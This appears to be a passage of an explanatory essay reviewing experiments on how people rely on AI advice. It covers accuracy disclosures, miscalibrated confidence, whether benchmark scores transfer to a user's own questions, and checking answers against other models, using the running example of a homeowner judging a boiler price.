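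The comparisons made people's decisions worse, without reliably changing their reliance on the system or their trust in it. The researchers think the comparisons may have drawn attention to the risk that the system was wrong. Participants' comments also suggest that people judged the system partly by their opinion of the thing it was compared to. One participant distrusted the system because they thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, while others had never taken a French train. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw several comparisons, but these also weren't enough to produce appropriate reliance.

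These results count against the idea that people don't understand percentages. Participants who were less comfortable with numbers were not consistently better or worse at using the system than the rest. About a quarter of those who criticised the comparisons said the percentage was clear enough on its own. A simpler explanation is that 75% was close to what people already assumed about the system, as 60% was in the game-show experiment. However, He and colleagues didn't ask participants what they had expected.

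The researchers' explanation is that people overestimate their own accuracy. Someone who thinks she judges loans correctly 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well she understands the figure. The main experiment didn't ask participants to rate their own accuracy, so this is an inference, but the game-show experiment supports it. Participants in that experiment were, on average, about 60% confident in their answers, but only about 35% of those answers were right. An AI that scored 60% therefore seemed no better to them than they were. If they had switched to its answer every time it disagreed with them, they would have been right 60% of the time instead of 46%.

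### Adding the user's own score

If the problem is that users overestimate their own accuracy, showing them their score next to the AI's should help. For example, the homeowner could read that the chatbot's price estimates are typically £300 out and hers £600 out. She would then know whose estimates were better without having to judge her own accuracy.

In the best test so far, a moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants who saw both their own score and the advisor's still gave the best advisor too little weight. So people don't underweight good advice only because they overestimate themselves, although those who greatly overrate themselves might learn more from seeing both scores.

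In a study by Green and Chen, summarised by He and colleagues, people made loan and pretrial decisions with an algorithm's help. They couldn't judge their own accuracy and didn't adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed. Explanations and feedback on each decision mostly had no effect. To learn from such feedback how she compares with the algorithm, a person has to keep count of both their errors. Someone given both accuracy percentages doesn't have to keep count, which makes the result from the moving-dots experiment more surprising.

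### Accuracy labels on competing systems

A user may also have to choose between several AI systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied this choice in an artificial market. Their 330 participants decided whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems decide. They then learned whether the answer was right, and each right answer earned them a small bonus.

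Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label of roughly 90% or 65% on each system. Every good system had the high label, but so did a third of the poor ones, like products that do well on a benchmark and badly in real use. The systems changed after every round, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

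A high label could therefore be misleading, but every system with a low label was poor. The table shows how often a delegated decision should be right in each market.

| Poor systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System chosen from those with a high label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, a typical person should delegate when three systems are poor, delegate only if they can see the labels when six are poor, and never delegate when nine are poor.

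Participants didn't follow this pattern. Across people with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The labels didn't reliably change these rates, but they did help people choose which system to use. This raised accuracy by about 12 points when three systems were poor and by 8 points when six were. When nine were poor, the gain was only about 3 points and wasn't reliable. People with labels in the six-poor market did about as well as people without labels in the three-poor market.

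So labels can help people choose between AIs even when an accuracy percentage doesn't change how much they rely on any of them. This may be because picking the higher of two labels is easy, while deciding whether to delegate at all requires comparing the AI's accuracy with one's own. In the worst market, participants also had to work out how many systems were poor, knowing that a third of poor systems carried a high label. Few people judging hotel reviews are likely to work out that six low labels imply nine poor systems, and therefore that three of the four systems with high labels are also poor.

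Participants without labels overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they learned after each round whether the answer was right.

A final group of 30 people faced nine poor systems but also saw a rating of the data behind each one. With the rating and the accuracy label, they could identify the good system with certainty. They almost never chose a poor system, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no labels. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and so earned almost a fifth less than if they had delegated everything. Judging by their earnings, they were right on only about half of the decisions they kept.

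Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. The wish for control may matter more here than in most advice experiments, because participants had to hand over the decision before seeing the AI's answer, while someone who sees the answer first can still make the final choice. Real users would also usually gain less than participants in this market could by using labels to avoid a poor system. A system that is right on 15% of yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin flip, and few products are that bad.

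### Accuracy by kind of question

Nobody could tell participants in the market experiment where a good system's remaining errors were. A user who knows that an AI is good at boilers and bad at washing machines can follow its advice on boilers but not on washing machines, which gives her 5 more right answers in the invented example. She can do this without knowing how sure the AI is about any particular question, as long as she recognises which kind of question she has.

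In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The study had 225 participants across three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them notice where the AI failed and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were.

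This is more encouraging than the results for a single percentage, plausibly because a user knows from a warning about a particular kind of case when to do something different, whereas "75% accurate" leaves her to work out which quarter of the answers are wrong. The warning's usefulness also depends less on her opinion of herself, since even an overconfident person can use information about where an AI usually fails. However, someone has to find those weak spots first, and users have to be able to recognise them. A warning that the AI does badly on "unusual" boilers wouldn't help a homeowner who doesn't know whether hers is unusual.

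### The accuracy behind each confidence level

In the invented example, the most informative disclosure is how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Without it, users have to notice for themselves when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the first of two experiments, 126 participants chose which of three cities each photograph showed. They then saw an AI's suggestion, with its confidence as a percentage, and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Before the main task, participants practised with the AI on a set of photographs and answered questions about the AI.

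| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted it about equally. But they still acted on the percentages it gave, so they accepted too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much right advice from the underconfident one. In both cases, an average error of 10 points in the AI's stated confidence reduced the benefit of its advice by around two fifths.

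In the second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people much more help. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed them whether each practice answer was right, and summarised the AI's performance at the end of the practice. About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. (The rest missed it despite having read it.)

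When people knew the AI was overconfident, they followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their decisions were no better overall. People who knew the AI was underconfident still rejected too much of its advice.

Participants lost trust in the predictions of both the overconfident and the underconfident AI, as well as in their stated confidence, although both AIs were exactly as accurate as the calibrated one. A rational user would have adjusted the confidence figures instead. If the overconfident AI's figures were all about 10 points too high, she could subtract 10 from each and have an AI as useful as the calibrated one. If the underconfident AI's figures were all 10 points too low, she should add 10 and rely on it more, because the disclosure meant that it was better than it claimed.

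Seeing the AI make mistakes during practice probably didn't lower trust, because participants with the calibrated AI received the same feedback about an equally accurate AI and their trust didn't fall reliably. It seems more likely that people take any sign of miscalibration as a sign of a bad AI. Participants who were told the AI was overconfident also weren't told by how much, so they had to estimate the correction from a few practice questions. Li and colleagues gave the description and the feedback together, so we can't separate their effects. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to the correction itself, for example "when this AI says 80%, it is right 70% of the time".

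The easiest way to provide that correction might be to adjust the AI's confidence figures before anyone sees them. The calibrated AI in the first experiment had, in effect, already been corrected this way, and its users gained the most without needing to know anything about calibration.

### Disclosures about something other than accuracy

Developers can be open about an AI without revealing how often it is right, for example by disclosing that the advice came from an AI. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by Leib and colleagues, published in 2024, in which people could lie about the result of a die roll. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased lying whether it came from an AI or a person, and knowing the source made no notable difference. That advice was about ethics, not facts, but the homeowner would learn just as little about boiler prices from such a label, because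 she already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

For the medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of the AI's answers did about as much harm when the advice was wrong as good when it was right. Explanations can look like evidence, but they lead users to follow an AI more without showing them when they should. By contrast, the game-show participants who learned that their AI was right 20% of the time followed it less, and they had a specific reason to do so.

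### How the disclosures compare

None of these experiments tested all the disclosures on the same task, so the table compares results from different people making different decisions.

| Disclosure | Effect on reliance | Effect on decisions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Unknown, but many people still follow wrong answers | Unknown | Very weak, with no comparison group |
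| One percentage, lower than people expect | Falls | Better with a 40% AI, and probably prevents a loss with a 20% one | Moderate, from one fairly large experiment |
| One percentage, close to what people expect | Little or no change | Little or no change | Fairly good, from experiments on different tasks |
| One percentage of 90% or more | Rises, but by too little | Limited by continued under-reliance | Moderate |
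| Percentage with a familiar comparison | No reliable change | Worse in one experiment | Moderate that it doesn't help, weak that it harms |
| Percentage beside the user's own score | Still too low | No overall improvement in how people weighted advice | Weak, from one small experiment |
| Accuracy labels on competing systems | No change in how often people delegate, but better choice of system | Better unless nearly all the systems are poor | Moderate, from one simulated market |
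| Accuracy by kind of question | Rises where the AI is better | Can improve | Promising, from one set of studies on three tasks |
| Notice that confidence is too high or too low, with feedback | Less use of wrong advice from an overconfident AI, but also less use of right advice | No reliable improvement | Moderate, though the notice and the feedback came together |

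## Whether a record on other questions applies to this one

A published accuracy figure almost always comes from questions other than the user's own, so if the homeowner looks up her chatbot's accuracy, she has to work out whether the figure is relevant to the price of a boiler.

### Records an ordinary user can find

The easiest records to find are the developers' own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, gives the model's scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. One from Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.1 declined to answer.

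Outside groups also run tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture or video work, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate at the time, 15.8%. Someone checking how good the leading models of 2026 are could therefore find 98% or 15.8%, and both figures could be correct.

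EU law will add another kind of record. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to mention foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate. These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation gave systems in eight listed areas, including hiring and education, another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates has until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones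 the problem.

The accuracy statements won't help the homeowner even then, because estimating boiler prices isn't on the list. And the instructions go to the organisation that uses a system, so a job applicant may never see the figures for the software that ranked her.

### From a published figure to one answer

Suppose the homeowner learns that her chatbot got 90% of the questions right on some test. She asks it whether £3,900 is a fair price, and it answers yes. To conclude that this answer is about 90% likely to be right, she needs four premises:

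1. Whoever measured the 90% did it properly.
2. The system answering her is the one they measured.
3. Her question resembles the ones in the test.
4. She doesn't consult the chatbot mainly on hard questions.

### Whether the measurement was sound

In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in its advertising.

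A claim like that is very hard to support. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on which errors they counted as severe, so the duty to define the figure is as important as the duty to get it right.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026) reported that, of eight public benchmarks, Epoch had verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. A developer may also have trained its model for the test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. If a model has seen the answers to 30% of a test and gets 80% of the remaining questions right, it will score 86%, but a user with new questions should expect 80%.

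Even an accurate score may not measure how often the AI is right. Hong and colleagues graded AI models on work that Epoch's staff do, and the top models scored 65%, which was the share of the grading criteria their work met. But a human employee who had handed in the same work would have had to revise or redo every task.

### Whether the same system is answering

You can't reliably tell from a model's name which system produced a result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos's score on boiler prices would probably hold for Fable, but its score on finding software flaws might not.

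Records also go out of date quickly. On 23 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that its successor had scored 174 by 11 November. A user who relied on the October figure in mid-November would have underrated the new model, and she might not have noticed that her app had changed models.

The same version can perform differently in different settings, too. GPT-5 had a worse Brier score at low reasoning effort than at standard effort in the confidence tests described earlier. The Center for AI Safety tested the models with improved scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task in steps. The 15.8% is therefore a result for Fable 5 with that software, which someone using an ordinary chat window doesn't have.

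### Whether the question resembles those in the test

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Someone choosing between them for this kind of work would have had no reason to prefer either based on the index.

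One organisation's tasks are a small sample, though, and the October round had only 11. The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65% in that round, which is consistent with their similar index scores. A general score may therefore be a fair guide on average and still miss a large difference on one kind of work.

The ranking of the models also changes with the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points below it on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, although Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's tasks. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but it deliberately leaves out industries such as real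 estate and has nothing close to the homeowner's question.

Even a record on very similar questions doesn't always apply. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle in which football players swap positions and the reader has to keep track of who is playing where. Llama-2 70B, an older model, solved one such puzzle and failed another with almost the same wording.

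### Whether the user asks mainly hard questions

The homeowner asks a chatbot about boilers, but not about things she already knows, such as the price of a light bulb. If other users do the same, the questions people bring to an AI will be harder than the ones they answer for themselves, and possibly harder than those in a test.

Suppose an AI is right on 97% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones, and that 19% of the questions in a test are hard. Its score will be

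0.81 × 97% + 0.19 × 60% = 90%

For a user whose questions are 60% hard, the AI will be right

0.40 × 97% + 0.60 × 60% = 75%

of the time. The table gives the result for other mixtures.

| Share of questions that are hard | How often the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 19% (the test) | 90% |
| 40% | 82% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% |

The 90% figure is accurate here, and the same AI is answering the same kinds of question, but this user will see two and a half times as many errors as she expects. If she is 80% sure of an answer and the AI disagrees, then under the switching rule she should give way to an AI that is right 90% of the time but not to one that is right 75% of the time. When she can see that a question is hard, she needs the 60% figure.

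A test score can also understate how reliable an AI will be. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks measure progress at the limits of what AI can do, so their questions are harder than most of what people ask. An AI that scores 60% on a test of only hard questions will be right far more often for someone who asks mostly routine ones.

All of this assumes that the questions a user finds hard are also hard for the AI, which isn't always true. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 problems from an international school maths test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it was no more likely to fail on the problems that most people got wrong. Someone who asked it only the problems she couldn't solve herself would have had little reason to expect a lower score. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this describes the best models,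 and the pattern may not hold in other subjects. But it means that a user can't correct a published accuracy figure based only on how hard she finds the question.

### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

People make this correction anyway. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a given maths problem and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. For ChatGPT, the drop was about half as steep as for a person, but it should have been close to zero.

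Participants then learned how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and revised their prediction. A failure lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if it was hard. This makes sense for a human advisor, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at algebra, but it made little sense for ChatGPT, whose failures on these problems were almost unrelated to how easy people found them.

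Seeing more results didn't fully cure the habit. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours, with these success rates:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue problems (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green problems (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

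The best policy is to give people the blue problems and the AI the green ones, which gets 72% right if there are equal numbers of each. Giving everything to the AI gets 66%. When the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, and 55% chose the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think the name and the typing encouraged people to reason about the AI as they would about a person, and to assume that if it was so much better at the hard problems, it must be better at the easy ones too.

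The same habit can drive people away from a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, sometimes misinterprets a parent's question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of these failures. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to fit the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but the second is a stranger mistake for a person to make. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in Dewey. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

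A bizarre error can be a good reason to lose trust, since it could mean that a system misreads questions in ways users can't easily predict. But parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who left because of one odd reply probably gave up good advice.

### Failures that people don't see coming

Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise across a much wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, then estimated the chance again.

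For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't affect whether they expected the model to get its sums right. When people did change their estimates, they did so regularly enough that a small language model trained on their judgements could predict when it would happen. It predicted that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

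Vafa and colleagues then used this trained model to simulate people's expectations of eight real systems and compared them with the systems' results. GPT-4 matched the expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. But when they weighted errors as heavily as someone who would use an AI only if at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, behind much weaker models. They conclude that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

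In their hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to use it only for arithmetic, and its answers are always right. A user who tries the second sees it handle multivariable calculus, trusts it with all her maths, and gets wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

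GPT-4 came last by a small margin, scoring 0.379 against the best system's 0.392. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score is roughly how much people would doubt a system, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. For all eight systems, people would have put the chance of a right answer at a little over 60% on those questions. People in the simulation also see only one earlier answer, and all the systems are now old. The simulation is better evidence that people can learn little from one answer about where a model will fail than that better models are more dangerous.

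### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

Someone who has used a chatbot for a while has often seen it do well or badly on tasks other than the one at hand. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested what people do with such experience. Its 240 participants worked on three tasks, in random order, with what they believed was a single AI assistant. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or answer themselves, and then saw the correct answer.

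The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right. Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task gave estimates 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finished the picture task thinking the AI was right 85% of the time, and another finished the grammar task thinking 45%, their estimates for travel planning would start 12 to 16 points apart, even though the AI is equally accurate at it for both.

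Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because a rational user would start afresh with each task, but that seems too strict. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, success with pictures is some evidence about travel, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately. Participants made a less excusable error within each task. They revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, so a mistaken first impression lasted longer than it should have.

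*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go closely together, and still did after seeing evidence that they didn't. A programmer who has watched a chatbot write good code for a month may well put more trust in the boiler prices it gives her. She would be right to do so only to the extent that chatbots that write good code also give accurate boiler prices.

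### Why an imperfect record can still be worth having

Published figures are still useful even though none of the four premises is ever completely true. To decide how much weight to give the AI's advice, a user has to assume something about its accuracy. If she rejects every record that doesn't match her question exactly, she'll have to guess without any record.

Statisticians call the group of cases behind a probability its reference class, and choosing one always involves a compromise between relevance and sample size. A test of 20 questions about boiler prices would fit the homeowner's question well, but an AI whose true accuracy is 75% could easily score 65% or 85% on it by luck. A test of 1,000 general questions would measure the AI's accuracy to within two or three percentage points, but mostly on subjects she didn't ask about.

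The general test is more useful the more closely accuracy on it correlates with accuracy on boiler questions. Suppose AI systems average 70% on boiler questions and 80% on the general test, with a standard deviation of 10 points between systems on each and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If the homeowner's chatbot scored 90% on the general test, 10 points above average, her best estimate of its accuracy on boiler questions is 70% + 0.8 × 10 points = 78%.

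| What she does with the 90% | Her estimate for boilers | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 100 |
| Adjusts it to her question | 78% | 36 |
| Takes it at face value | 90% | 180 |

Adjusting the record removes almost two thirds of her squared error. If she takes it at face value, she does worse than with no record, even though the correlation is high. If the correlation were 0.5, adjusting the record would still remove a quarter of the squared error.

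Nobody has published the correlation for boiler prices, so the homeowner would have to guess it. Lee's figures suggest that it isn't zero for the subjects that benchmarks cover, since GPT-6 Astra's scores for maths and software were both within four points of its overall score. In the experiments where people saw a high accuracy figure, they tended to rely on the AI too little, so taking the figure at face value may be the less common mistake. With an estimate of 78%, she should accept the chatbot's word that £3,900 is a fair price unless she is more than 78% sure that it isn't.

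## What a user can do without a record

Even if the homeowner doesn't know how accurate the chatbot is on boiler prices, she can test it on questions she can already answer, write down her own answer before asking, ask again or ask other AIs, look for a source, or decline to decide. Each option has a drawback, usually the time it takes, and most will sometimes lead her to reject good advice.

### Testing the AI on known answers

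If she has no record, she can make a small one by asking the chatbot questions whose answers she knows. Suppose she expects it to be right 80% of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. If it then gets six out of ten test questions right, the combined total is 14 out of 20, so her estimate should fall to 70%. If she is 75% sure that £3,900 is too much and the chatbot calls it fair, she should now keep her own view, though she should have deferred to the chatbot when her estimate was 80%.

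How far the estimate falls depends on how firmly she held it. The same test would lower her 80% to 63% if she had given it only as much weight as two earlier answers, but only to 78% if she had given it as much weight as a hundred.

The test might take ten minutes, and it can underrate a good AI. An AI that is right 80% of the time will score six or fewer out of ten in about 12% of tests, and those testers would then reject some advice they should have followed.

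A bigger problem is that the questions whose answers she can check may not resemble the ones she needs answered. She often knows about things that many people have written about, and the AI learned from their writing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wanted questions that an AI would get wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*, because they expected online text to mention these rarely. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Someone who had tested it on the plots of famous films might well have decided that it knew a lot about cinema.

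A specialist who tests an AI on the hardest parts of her own field may have the opposite bias and underrate it for everyday questions. The homeowner's best test questions are about bills she has already seen, such as those for her last boiler service or a neighbour's new boiler, even if she has only a few.

### Writing down an answer first

A person who writes down her answer before asking the AI can see whether it disagreed with her and how far she moved towards its answer. If she also writes down a range, she has an estimate of her own accuracy. A homeowner who is 95% sure that the fair price lies between £2,000 and £4,000 implies a standard deviation of about £500, which is one of the two numbers she needs to weight the advice. If she tends to be overconfident, her true standard deviation is larger and the advice deserves more weight.

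Whether working alone before using an AI improves the final answer seems to depend on how much time there is. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that people who worked alone first did better on a critical-thinking task when they had enough time, but worse when they were hurried. Having the AI from the start had the opposite effect.

People may then cling to what they wrote. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other was correct. They changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time. We can't tell whether they should have switched more often, because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, and no group saw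 the advice before answering. But with a good advisor, switching so rarely would leave students with fewer right answers. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and a student switches in 15% of them regardless of who is right, she will end up with about 29 right answers instead of the 80 she would get by always switching.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

Designers can also build pauses into the software, known as cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation, where checklists and "time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking users to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did. Users often found the most effective versions frustrating.

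*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in a trial with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or that left out the last step of the calculation.

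The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns show how often people would choose correctly between following and rejecting the advice if they kept behaving this way.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right choices if half the advice is right | Right choices if 80% of it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
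| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and unstated answers both made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though that drop wasn't statistically reliable. The tradeoff looks acceptable in the experiment because about half the advice was wrong. With an AI that is right in 80% of its disagreements with the user, both would do more harm than good. None of the interventions reliably changed how many questions people answered correctly in the end.

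Advice that left the answer unstated took the most time. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw the answer stated. When the advice was better than their own estimate, only 67% of them moved towards it at all, compared with 91% of those who saw the answer. A user who asks a chatbot for hints instead of answers should expect similar drawbacks.

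The reminder did best on the logic questions, but it made no reliable difference to how well people used advice on the jars. Kıyak and colleagues tested a similar notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and unlike the chatbot experiments described earlier, their trial included a comparison group that didn't see the notice. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted the advice so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. The trial was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

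A warning about AI may not change how people use a particular answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a lesson about AI's unreliability lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce how much specific false claims influenced their reasoning.

### Asking the same AI again

Asking a question twice takes a few seconds. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers are much less informative than they seem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 people who each put questions to OpenAI models 50 times over. On very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

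Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 52% of the time when its answers were consistent, and about a third of the time when they varied more. Consistency was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but a user who took it as proof would have been wrong almost half the time. Newer models will get more of these questions right. Part of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the position of the options, so a user who asks again should change their order, and probably the wording too.

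### Asking several AIs

Asking a second AI should be a better check than asking the first one again, but only if the second makes different mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 questions, including 16 of the 20 that the first AI gets wrong. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If 15 of each AI's 20 errors are on the same questions, they disagree on only 10 questions, including 5 that the first AI gets wrong, and when they agree, they are right 83% of the time.

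AI models often share errors, partly because developers train them on much of the same text. An outdated price on a popular website can end up in several models. Developers also sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company appears to have announced any connection between the models. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

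The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, averaging three forecasts lowers the expected squared error by 53% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 15% at 0.77.

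Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't make up for a missing track record. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often didn't pick it, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 5.2% of problems in a maths test. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one.

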